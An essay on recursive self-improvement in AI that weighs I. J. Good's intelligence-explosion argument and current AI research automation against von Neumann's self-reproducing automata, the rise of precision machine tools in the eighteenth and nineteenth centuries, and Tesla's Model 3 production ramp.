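# Machines that build better machines, and the question of recursive self-improvement in AI

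## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are in turn better at making their successors. One pass of this loop, from a machine to the successor it helped make, is a generation. In "full" RSI, humans do none of the work in the loop. RSI is part of an older and broader question about whether building a thing once differs in some deep way from building the capacity to reproduce it or improve on it. Mathematicians, factory engineers and programmers have all faced that question, and their answers bear on what AI companies are now trying to do.

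By late 2026 those companies were using their own models to help build the next ones. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes AI agents (systems that use tools as well as answer questions) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Nobody has publicly shown a line of models that needs no people and in which each model is better at building models than the one before.

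### Four achievements

A locksmith can make a single door key by hand, filing a blank until it turns the lock. The job takes skill and patience, and it produces only the key. The locksmith may not even know how deep the cuts are.

Making the same key a hundred times is a different job. It takes a record of the depth of each cut, blanks of equal thickness, a tool that holds its setting, and a test of each key in the lock. The filing is no harder than before, and most of the new effort goes into the record and the test.

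A key-cutting machine in a hardware shop runs a guide along the original key while a cutting wheel follows the same path on a blank. It makes keys faster than a person can, but it cannot make another key-cutting machine. When someone cuts a key from a copy, and then another from that copy, small errors in depth can add up until a key no longer turns.

The fourth achievement is a machine that builds machines that are better at making things. A workshop robot might build key-cutting machines, each more accurate than the last. The keys would improve too, but the robot's own ability to build might not. For the improvement to be recursive, the robot would also have to build a better robot.

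Most published AI work resembles the robot that never changes. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which reviews existing self-improving systems and proposes a new one, reports that the part doing the improving is almost always a fixed program, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". This finding helps justify the proposed system, which is meant to fill that gap, but the distinction between improving the system and improving the loop is the right one to look for.

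### Three things "harder in kind" can mean

Someone who calls the fourth achievement harder in kind than the first may have a threshold in mind, a level of precision or complexity below which no amount of effort is enough. If each robot builds robots slightly less accurate than itself, the line fails after a few generations, and starting with a thousand robots doesn't prevent this. If the offspring are at least as accurate as their parents, the line can continue. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a threshold of this sort for machines in general, a level of complexity below which they make only machines simpler than themselves.

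A more modest claim is that the work is of the same kind, but there is much more of it. A key cutter has many parts, and a robot that makes all of them needs many processes, each one ordinary engineering. Building AI models can be similar. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of the jobs: data scientists work on theory, coders put it into practice, systems engineers prepare small models for production scale, other staff look for new training data, and safety teams check the results. A system that did four of these jobs would still have to wait for people to do the fifth. The article gives negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers as an example of a task that is hard to automate. On this view, one measures progress by counting the tasks that remain, though the last few may be the hardest.

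The claim can also concern feedback, where each gain affects the size of the next. Suppose one generation adds 10 points to a machine's score and every later gain is half the one before. The total gain approaches 20 points but never passes it. Now suppose every later gain is 1.2 times the one before. Ten generations then add about 260 points. The first generation is identical in both cases, so a single successful generation gives almost no evidence about which case holds. Which case holds depends on the returns to research, which economists and AI forecasters have tried to estimate.

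More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a laboratory might have to complete many ordinary tasks before any strong feedback begins, and the feedback might then die out.

### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known argument that the feedback would grow comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of the article on memory and meaning in the human brain, which he thought a designer of such a machine would need to understand. The argument itself takes three sentences. With its unstated step written in, it runs:

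1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. **The weak premise, which Good left unstated:** those machines would be better designers too, by a large enough margin and soon enough for the process to repeat without running down.
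5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 is also fairly safe, because if people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to design a better one. Good then concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but premise 4 is very doubtful.

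A better machine need not be a better designer of machines. It might just calculate faster or cut keys more accurately. A defender of Good can answer that his machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities, so it could set out to design a better designer and would probably succeed. That seems right, but it establishes only one more generation, not the size of the gain. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the designers can keep getting better while the gains shrink towards nothing, as in the case that stops at 20 points. Good's argument is also about design, and a design still has to be turned into a working machine. If that takes months of experiments and new factories, a very quick designer will spend most of that time waiting.

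The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a related distinction in 2015, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. His lowest level is self-modification, where a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. According to the 2026 paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI. Good's premise 4 requires more than strong RSI, because a system's ability to improve could grow too slowly to matter.

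Many researchers still take the conclusion seriously. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample was small, and "could" leaves premise 4 open. Good's line about the last invention also included the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

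### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting what comes next. This is the longest and most expensive stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. The article reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had put off pretraining its next flagship by at least six weeks. Later training (often called "post-training") adjusts the weights again, using chosen examples and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve. Evaluation then tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Engineers also put the model inside a scaffold, ordinary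 code that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Every stage uses compute, the processing power needed to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Improvements to any of these parts can lead to progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz looked at figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He read them as showing that pretraining differed little between the two models, and that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to models that reason at length. His reading is not settled, because the measure has known problems, such as its dependence on how each model splits up text.

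### A program that rewrites itself, and a laboratory that trains a successor

The "self" in self-improvement can be a single program that edits its own code. A program built on a language model usually edits its scaffold, the code and instructions around the model, because these are easy to read and change, and it leaves the model's weights as they were. It tests each edit and keeps it if the score goes up. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as the faster loop and changes to the model itself as the slower one.

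At an AI company, the "self" in self-improvement is much looser. The current model writes code and runs experiments, and the company then trains a separate model, leaving the old one unchanged. The "self" that improves over the generations is the whole laboratory, with its staff, models and compute. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

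Researchers can test an edit to a scaffold by running the program with and without it. It is hard to tell how much one model contributed to the next, because the new model also reflects more compute, new data and a year of human ideas. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of the work AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements trace back to AI's ideas.

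The Los Angeles Times reported that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others count only a fully autonomous process. The AI Security Institute uses the narrow definition, in which no human intervention is necessary. RSI has existed for years under the broad definition but does not exist yet under the narrow one, so much of the dispute over whether it has begun is about what the term means.

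A survey of the research literature offers a finer sorting. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, first by what the system improves:

| What the system improves | What this includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | revising answers, editing its scaffold, adjusting weights while at work | 393 |
| Its weights, in a training phase | learning from data or rewards that it generated | 340 |
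| Its evaluator | improving the tests and judges that decide what counts as better | 318 |
| The research process | proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

Their other axis is who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a system with a human on the loop. The system reviews its past work, traces its errors and trains a new model automatically, but the model must pass an evaluation before it serves customers.

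Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they collected study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, usually under human supervision. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, is rare. The papers are a sample, and one person classified them. The sample also includes only published work, which is a serious limit because the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish.

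Engineers who study self-reproducing machines use "closure" to mean the share of what the next generation needs that the present generation supplies. Even a program that approves its own edits has low closure if its chips, electricity and training data come from elsewhere. The figure also depends on what is counted. A robot that makes 95 per cent of its own parts by weight may be unable to make the one part that takes the most skill.

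### Four questions for every case

A factory, a printer and an AI laboratory have little in common on the surface. The same four questions make them comparable.

1. **What did people or other machines have to supply from outside?** For the key cutter the answer is blanks, electricity, an operator and the machine itself. For an AI laboratory it includes chips, data, money and the choice of what to work on.

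2. **Was the copy as good as the original?** A line of machines that loses a little accuracy each time will stop, even if the first copy looks perfect.

3. **Was the next generation better at building?** This is Good's weak premise turned into something one can check. A model with a higher score in mathematics may or may not be better at making models.

4. **Who or what checked the result?** A key has the lock, a cheap test that the key cutter cannot talk round. Many AI systems rely on something similar: 69 per cent of the 45 that *MetaRSI / RSI2* reviewed improve against targets that a machine can check, such as a suite of software tests or an answer key. Nobody has a test of that kind for whether a research question was worth asking.

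## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A key-cutting machine is more complicated than a key, and the factory that builds key-cutting machines is more complicated than either. It can be argued that a builder must always be more complicated than what it builds, because it needs a full description of the product as well as the equipment to carry the description out. Complexity would then fall with every generation, which is how *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes the products of factories. Living things are an exception. Bacteria make more bacteria, and over a very long time some simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

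These lines of reasoning contradict each other, but John von Neumann thought each seemed obvious while one was following it. He described the puzzle, and a way out of it, at the Hixon Symposium on the brain in 1948 and again in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In 1952 he started a long manuscript on the subject, which he had not finished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, completed the design and published it with the Illinois lectures as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The text of the lectures is not fully reliable, because the recording was poor and Burks reconstructed parts of them from notes.

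According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted very complex machines that could solve real problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. Nobody in 1949 understood organisms well enough for him to argue from biology, so he worked with imaginary machines whose every part he could specify.

### A machine in a pool of parts

In the Illinois lectures, the machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It catches a part, tests what kind it is and joins it to others. Burks pieced together a list of eight kinds of parts from people who had heard an earlier set of talks. Four kinds handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts.

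The value of the result depends on this list. Von Neumann warned that if the parts were as capable as whole organisms, they would already do what he wanted to explain. If they were single atoms, he would first have to solve a great deal of chemistry. He chose a dozen or so kinds of part as a common-sense compromise, and admitted that it left out the question of how to make the parts, which might be the more important half of the problem.

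Floating and welding are hard to treat mathematically, so his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid of squares instead, now known as a cellular automaton. Each square, or cell, is in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell follows the same rule to take a new state, based on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine on this grid is a pattern of states. It builds by extending an arm of cells into an empty area and sending signals along the arm, which set the state of one cell after another.

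### The blueprint that would have to contain itself

Suppose a machine carries a blueprint of what it builds, and it has to build a copy of itself. The copy needs a blueprint too, so the blueprint has to show a blueprint, which has to show another, and so on without end.

On the grid, one can see the difficulty by counting. Take a machine that fits in a rectangle of *a* by *b* cells. Its description needs one number for the state of each cell, six more for the size and position of the rectangle, a comma between each number and the next, and a full stop. Even if every number takes up only one cell, the description needs

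(*ab* + 6) + (*ab* + 5) + 1 = 2*ab* + 12 cells.

A machine that fills a 100-by-100 square has 10,000 cells, but its description has at least 20,012, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. Von Neumann noted that many variations on this scheme were possible, but he knew of none that directly avoided the problem.

His solution was to use the same description in two ways. The machine has three parts:

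- A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description mark by mark, without carrying it out.
- A controller, C, switches A and B on in turn, attaches the new description to the new machine and starts it.

Let M stand for A, B and C together, and d(M) for the description of M. This description covers the three parts and leaves itself out. Reproduction then goes as follows:

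1. At the start there is one M, which carries d(M).
2. C switches on A, which reads d(M) and builds a second M. The second M has no description yet.
3. C switches on B, which makes a copy of d(M).
4. C attaches the copy to the second M and starts it. There are now two machines, and each is an M that carries d(M).

There is no regress because the constructor, A, only has to build M. The copier, B, supplies the offspring's description, so the description doesn't need to describe itself. B can also stay the same size however long the description gets, just as one photocopier can copy a page or a whole book. Von Neumann called this copying the decisive step. In the Illinois version, B copies the description before A starts to build, and A uses up one of the copies, but the principle is the same.

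The argument isn't circular, because an engineer could design all three parts before deciding what to describe. A would build anything that has a description, B would copy any description, and C would run the two, but none of them can reproduce alone. The engineer would then write a description of all three parts and insert it into the machine.

Von Neumann's machine builds its copy from a description instead of examining its own body, for a practical reason. To find out what state a cell is in, the copier has to send signals into it. A working machine may react to those signals and change during the inspection, while a description stays the same. Von Neumann also suspected that copying a machine without a description would lead to logical paradoxes, but he did not prove it.

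### The same trick in two lines of code

Programmers know the trick from programs that print their own text, often called quines. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is the description. The second line uses it in both of von Neumann's ways, as a template for the whole program and as text to copy exactly into that template at the place marked `%r`. (In the template, `\n` means a new line and `%%` means a single percent sign.) The output is the same two lines as the program.

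A small change to the program shows what its descendants inherit. If someone adds the comment `# hello`, which Python ignores, to the end of the second line, the program still prints the original two lines, so the comment is lost after one generation. If the comment goes at the end of the quoted text instead, the program prints a version that has the comment in both places, and so does every later generation.

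The program can be this short because it relies on the Python interpreter, a far larger piece of software, for nearly everything it does. The program's closure is therefore very low.

### Offspring that do more than reproduce

So far the machine only copies itself. To get something more useful, an engineer adds the description of another machine, F, to the description that M carries. F can be anything A can build. The constructor now builds M and F together, and the copier supplies the offspring with d(M + F). The child is more complicated than its parent because it includes F, which the parent lacked.

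This breaks the supposed rule that complexity must fall when one machine builds another, but the gain is smaller than it looks. The plan for F was already in the parent's description, and someone had to put it there. Von Neumann accepted that the description of a machine is as complex as the machine. If the description counts as part of the parent, the parent already contained everything it passed on.

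New plans can also arise by accident. A random change in the working parts of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C will probably produce offspring that cannot reproduce. But if the change is in the part that covers F, the offspring has a slightly different machine, F′, in place of F. This offspring reproduces as well as its parent did and passes F′ on, because the copier duplicates whatever the description contains.

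Von Neumann compared the description to genes. Five years after his Hixon lecture, James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. Cells read it as instructions for making proteins and copy it base by base before they divide. Von Neumann also made inheritable changes part of his definition of self-reproduction. A growing crystal makes more crystal, but he thought nobody would want to call that self-reproduction in the full sense.

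### The complexity threshold

The construction shows that complexity need not fall from one generation to the next. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann also proposed a threshold, a number of parts above which machines can make others at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the number was "in the millions" but said he had no good estimate. He thought that above the threshold the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself.

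That is close to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described sixteen years later. Von Neumann's argument for it is much weaker than his argument for self-reproduction. He called his notion of complexity "vague, unscientific, and imperfect", and nobody can prove that a quantity has a threshold before defining the quantity. He had one design that works, which shows that the minimum size for self-reproduction is no larger than that design, but it may be far smaller. In his 1952 manuscript, he offered proofs that certain machines exist but did not claim that they are the smallest or the best.

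Later estimates of the size of von Neumann's own machine were lower than his guess. *From Idea to Reality* cites a figure of about 200,000 cells, published in 1955, for the machine with its description. This doesn't directly refute his guess, which counted parts in a pool rather than cells on a grid.

A machine above the threshold does not necessarily produce anything better than itself. For example, a machine that makes only perfect copies of itself is above the threshold, but its descendants never improve.

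### Myhill's improving line

In 1964, the logician John Myhill proved that a machine can produce offspring better than itself in one exact sense, without relying on chance. *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* shows that a machine can have an endless line of descendants, each able to prove everything its parent can prove and more.

A theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows where the extra results can come from. If a machine derives theorems of arithmetic from a list of axioms that do not contradict one another, it cannot derive the statement of arithmetic that amounts to "these axioms are consistent". But it can write that statement down, so it can build a child that has all the old axioms plus this one, and the child can do the same for its own child. The rule for finding the next axiom is short and never changes, so a finite description is enough for any number of generations.

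"Better" here means able to prove more theorems. The child machine may be no faster than its parent at finding any of them, and it is no better at building machines, since every generation uses the same rule to make the next.

The parent has no proof that the axiom it adds is true. A person outside the line of machines trusts it because they believe the first axioms, and if those are true, so are all the later ones. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, faces related limits on what a system can prove about itself.

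### Loops, crystals and what the problem was

In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a much smaller self-reproducing pattern, a loop of 86 cells on a grid where each cell can be in one of eight states. A short string of instructions circulates round the loop and out along an arm. The arm grows, turns left three times and closes into a second loop, which holds the same instructions. The process takes 151 steps. The loop has no universal constructor, so it can make another loop but not machines in general. In 1989 John Byl reduced the loop to 12 cells and the time to 25 steps.

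If the threshold is about reproduction alone, these loops are strong evidence against a minimum in the millions. But Burks had already taken the same objection to an absurd extreme in 1970, with an example that McMullin quotes in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*. In a grid where every cell is either zero or one, and a cell turns to one if any of its neighbours is one, a single cell in state one "reproduces" in every direction. The grid's rule accounts for all of this reproduction, just as the Python interpreter accounts for most of the self-printing program's.

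Burks proposed excluding such cases by requiring that a self-reproducing machine also be able to work as a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation given the right program. In 1973 Gabor Herman showed that this requirement was not enough. He designed a grid whose cells spread in the same trivial way but also contain the working part of a universal computer, and his cells were simpler than von Neumann's. Herman concluded that the ability to compute and construct anything is not, in itself, what makes self-reproduction interesting.

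Langton thought Burks's condition was too strict. He proposed instead that the machine should use its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Von Neumann's machine meets this condition, but so does Langton's loop, which McMullin tentatively regards as trivial.

McMullin, who works on artificial life at Dublin City University, argues that these conditions miss the problem von Neumann was trying to solve, which was how machines can make more complicated machines in a general way, with no fixed limit. A solution would be a large family of machines, from simple to very complicated, in which changes to the description lead from one member to another. Every member should also be able to reproduce, since natural selection requires that, among other things.

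Von Neumann's design provides such a family because M stays the same while F can be anything M can build. Even a useless F doesn't disrupt the copying. A loop allows almost no variation of this kind.

McMullin's reading fits the last of the Illinois lectures well, because von Neumann brought up the growth of complexity in living things there before he presented his design. On this reading, the threshold has no known value. Very small patterns can reproduce, but nobody has shown how small a machine can be and still have descendants that grow more complicated without limit.

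### Running the machine

No one built a working version for more than forty years. Umberto Pesavento completed one in 1994 with Renato Nobili of the University of Padua, and described it the following year in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. They used 32 cell states instead of von Neumann's 29. The three extra states let two signals cross without interfering, which had required a bulky arrangement of cells in the original design.

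Their machine reads its description several times. It first determines where the copy should go, then measures the description's length, then copies it mark by mark. Finally, it reads the part that describes the new machine, in groups of five marks, as instructions for the building arm. Pesavento's public demonstration built a simple loop of cells in 449,127 steps. He did not give the machine its own description because the full process would have taken too long to simulate.

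In 2008 a much faster method of simulating these grids cut the time for a full copy to minutes on an ordinary computer. The same year William Buckley published machines that reproduce under von Neumann's original 29-state rule.

| Pattern | Cell states | Cells in the body | Cells in a separate description | Steps to make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byl's loop (1989) | 7 | 12 | none | 25 |
| Langton's loop (1984) | 8 | 86 | none | 151 |
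| Nobili and Pesavento (1995) | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley (2008) | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |

The loops carry their instructions inside their bodies. In the two larger machines, the description is many times longer than the body, and most of the extra length comes from being able to build other things. At a thousand steps a second, the 1995 machine would take about two years to copy itself. As published, it could make only one copy, because it did not return to its starting state afterwards.

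### Parts, errors and direction

These machines show that it is logically possible for a machine to make its equal, or something more complicated than itself. Most of the practical difficulties are things von Neumann left out on purpose. In the pool, the parts are free, ready-made and unlimited, and he postponed the question of energy. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design has no way to repair damage. Designers of physical replicators, such as the RepRap printer, have to deal with these problems.

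Copying is also easier on the grid than in the physical world. The grid's rule involves no chance, so every copy is perfect and needs no checking. A physical copier makes mistakes, and is more likely to make them when the description is long. If a copier got one mark in 100,000 wrong, only about 23 per cent of its copies of Nobili and Pesavento's description would be free of errors.

Extra equipment can greatly reduce errors. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann imagined a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations and has to solve a problem that takes a trillion. It would make about 100 errors. Three such machines that compare results after every operation, and go with the majority, would get the problem wrong about once in 33 million attempts. This requires three times the machinery, and in a self-reproducing machine the description would have to cover all of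 it.

Even perfect copying would not make the descendants improve, because nothing in the design favours a better F over a worse one. In a brief passage on evolution, von Neumann mentioned two ways improvement might arise. Machines that spread across the same grid will collide, and these conflicts might lead to something like natural selection. He also saw no difficulty in adding devices that change a machine's description in response to what happens to it, so that its offspring would inherit the results of its experience. He thought this was a step in the right direction but needed a great deal more work. It would also need a definition of "efficiency" to determine whether later machines were better than earlier ones.

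## Machine tools and Tesla's Model 3 factory

Von Neumann gave his imaginary machine a supply of perfect parts, but eighteenth-century engineers had to make their own with tools too crude for the machines they had designed. Over the next hundred years, engineers used those tools to build far more accurate ones. People carried out every round of improvement, as they did at Tesla in 2017 and 2018, when the company had a working car but struggled to build the factory to make it.

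James Watt had the idea for his improved steam engine in 1765, then spent about ten years trying to build a full-sized one that worked. His main problem was getting the piston to fit its cylinder tightly. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, quotes Watt's complaint that an 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another. Watt packed the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but the engine still leaked.

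A machine that John Smeaton designed in 1769 for boring cannon shows why accurate cylinders were hard to make. Its cutter sat on the end of a long, light bar and was partly supported by the rough surface it was cutting, so it tended to follow the errors it was supposed to remove. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, so that the cutter followed the bar instead. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling, which Isegoria's *How precision engineers created the modern world* gives as about a tenth of an inch. The error had fallen from about one part in 50 to one part in 500, although Wilkinson built his machine with little more than hammers, chisels, files and simple lathes.

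### Why three plates and not two

Many machine tools guide their cutters along flat surfaces, and any error in the guide carries over to the part being cut. Nineteenth-century toolmakers could test whether a surface was flat without already having a flat one to compare it with. They used three iron plates, none of them flat to begin with.

Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, explained why two plates are not enough to make a flat surface, in an account that Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints. He coated one plate thinly with colour and rubbed another over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down, and he repeated this until the colour spread evenly. The two plates then fitted each other, but one might be slightly domed and the other hollow to match.

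A third plate exposes the error. The toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, set out a routine that works roughly like this:

1. Scrape plates A and B until they fit. Suppose that A is now slightly hollow and B bulges by the same amount.
2. Scrape plate C until it fits A, without touching A. C now bulges as much as B does.
3. Put B and C together. The two bulges meet in the middle and leave a gap round the edge, so the hidden error shows up at twice its size.
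4. Scrape B and C by equal amounts until they fit each other. Both are now closer to flat.
5. Fit A to B, then try A against C. If they don't fit, go round again.

The logic is short enough to write out. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge in each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so A and B fit whenever *a* + *b* = 0, which allows any size of error. If all three pairs fit, then

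*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations make *b* and *c* both equal to −*a*. The third then becomes −2*a* = 0, so all three plates are flat.

CircuitousRoot, a website on old workshop methods, warns that the usual short version of this argument is too simple. The algebra above covers bulges and hollows but not twists. Suppose all three plates have one pair of opposite corners high and the other pair low. When two of them lie face to face, the high corners of one meet the low corners of the other, so every pair fits. Giving one plate a quarter turn fixes this by bringing high corners against high corners. DIYSwede (2021), an amateur toolmaker writing on a hobby forum, calls this step crucial. A forum post is weak evidence, but readers can check the geometry with two bent playing cards.

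Roe thinks Whitworth's own contribution was to finish the plates by scraping. Toolmakers in Henry Maudslay's London workshop already made plates in threes, but they relied partly on rubbing them together. Other toolmakers put grinding powder between the plates. Nobody could control where the powder cut, and IMechE, the British institution for mechanical engineers, notes that the powder could spread one plate's error to the others. With a scraper, a worker could remove metal exactly where the colour showed.

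Nothing used in the routine, including the scraper, has to be accurate at the start. The work needs only a test that shows the remaining error and a way to remove a little metal at a time. According to the 1912 paper *The testing of plane surfaces*, this is the only way to originate a true plane, and any one of the three plates can then serve as the standard for making more. Holtzapffel advised keeping one plate aside for this, because copying a good standard is much easier than originating one. The hard part with flat plates, unlike cars, is therefore making the first good one.

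### Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe

A lathe spins a piece of work against a cutting tool. On the common lathes of 1800, a treadle and a springy wooden pole turned the work back and forth while the operator held the tool by hand. Henry Maudslay built lathes that held the tool in a sliding holder, called a slide-rest. A long screw, called the lead screw, pulled the holder along, and gears connected this screw to the spinning work. The tool therefore moved the same distance with each turn of the work and cut an even thread.

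Inventors before Maudslay had tried most of these parts separately. Roe credits him with combining them in a machine strong and precise enough to be useful.

But a lathe of this kind needs a good screw to make a good screw. Maudslay made his first lead screws by pressing a hardened, crescent-shaped knife at a carefully set angle against a cylinder of wood, tin or soft metal. As the cylinder turned, the slanting edge drove it steadily sideways, and a second tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best in his first lathe.

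At first he changed the lead screw whenever he wanted a different thread. By about 1800 he could cut many different threads with one good lead screw, which had 30 threads to the inch, and a set of 28 gear wheels with 15 to 50 teeth. For example, if a 15-tooth wheel on the work side drives a 50-tooth wheel on the lead screw, the lathe cuts 30 × 50 ÷ 15 = 100 threads to the inch.

A lathe also copies the faults of its lead screw, so Maudslay needed other ways to make screws more accurate. He chose the best of many screws, and he used a long nut, which rests on many threads at once, so that an error in any one thread matters less. For one five-foot screw he made a nut that gripped 600 threads. Instrument makers used that screw to mark scales for astronomy.

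The first planing machines, which cut flat surfaces, also had to be made by cruder methods. Richard Roberts, who had worked for Maudslay, built one in 1817 that still survives. Its bed has chisel and file marks, which suggest that he made it without a planing machine.

### From three-eighths of an inch to a ten-thousandth

Whitworth thought that accurate measurement depended on first having true planes. His measuring machine held an object between two flat faces, with a small loose piece of metal in the gap. A fine screw closed the gap by a millionth of an inch for each division on a wheel. According to a description reproduced by Research Press, a change of one division determined whether the loose piece fell under its own weight or stayed in place.

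| Date | Work | Error, or smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1774 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 3/8 inch |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | about 1/10 inch |
| About 1800 | Cutting on a Maudslay lathe | several thousandths of an inch |
| By 1831 | Maudslay's bench micrometer | a thousandth of an inch (measured) |
| 1856 | Workshop fitting, according to Whitworth | a ten-thousandth of an inch |
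| 1856 | Whitworth's measuring machine | a millionth of an inch (measured) |

The figure for the lathe comes from The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*, the museum's description of its own machine. The table compares different jobs, so it doesn't give a true rate of progress. A large cylinder is harder to make accurately than a small part, and a machine that can detect a millionth of an inch cannot necessarily cut to it. Even so, the gain from Watt's cylinder to Whitworth's workshop is more than a thousandfold. Roe dates most of the change in machine tools to 1800–1840, followed by refinements but few new principles.

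### How the improvements spread

Better tools made it easier to build better tools, but knowledge also passed from one generation of toolmakers to the next. Roberts, Whitworth and several other leading toolmakers had worked for Maudslay and took his methods and standards with them. People also supplied the designs, the metal, the money and the reasons for wanting greater accuracy, so the tools' closure was low.

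*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how American toolmakers carried improvements from one customer industry to another. Until about 1840, high transport costs kept most machine builders local, and each made many kinds of machine. As the railways spread, firms began to specialise. Their customers included makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars, who sold very different products but needed many of the same operations on metal. Rosenberg called this technological convergence.

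A tool that solved one customer's problem could therefore help the next. Turret lathes hold several cutting tools ready for use. Manufacturers developed new ones to make bicycle hubs, and locomotive builders then used them to make crankpins. Bicycles needed ball bearings, whose balls had to be round, hard and identical in size. This led to better grinding machines, which car makers later needed too. After 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30 per cent of all machine tools.

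Rosenberg thought economists paid too much attention to dramatic inventions and too little to the combined effect of small ones. If he was right, asking which machine began the improvement may be a mistake. A large share of the feedback ran through customers who had no interest in machine tools for their own sake.

### "The machine that builds the machine"

In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, began calling the factory "the machine that builds the machine". In a company plan that July, he described the factory as a product with successive versions. He thought a five- to tenfold improvement was possible by the third version, with each version taking about two years.

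In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that scaling up production of a new technology is 1,000 to 10,000 per cent harder than making a few prototypes, or roughly ten to a hundred times as hard.

By then Tesla had been through the launch of the Model 3, its first car for the mass market. It had aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. In July of that year Musk forecast more than 1,500 cars for September alone, but Tesla made 260 in the whole quarter. The company moved the 5,000 target to March 2018 and then to June. Its quarterly production reports give the output:

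| Quarter | Weekly target for the end of the quarter | Model 3s made in the quarter | Made in the last seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 5,000, later dropped | 2,425 | 793 (working days) |
| January–March 2018 | 2,500 | 9,766 | 2,020 |
| April–June 2018 | 5,000 | 28,578 | 5,031 |

Tesla reached the target about six months late, in one exceptional week. It averaged about 2,200 cars a week that quarter and about 4,100 the next.

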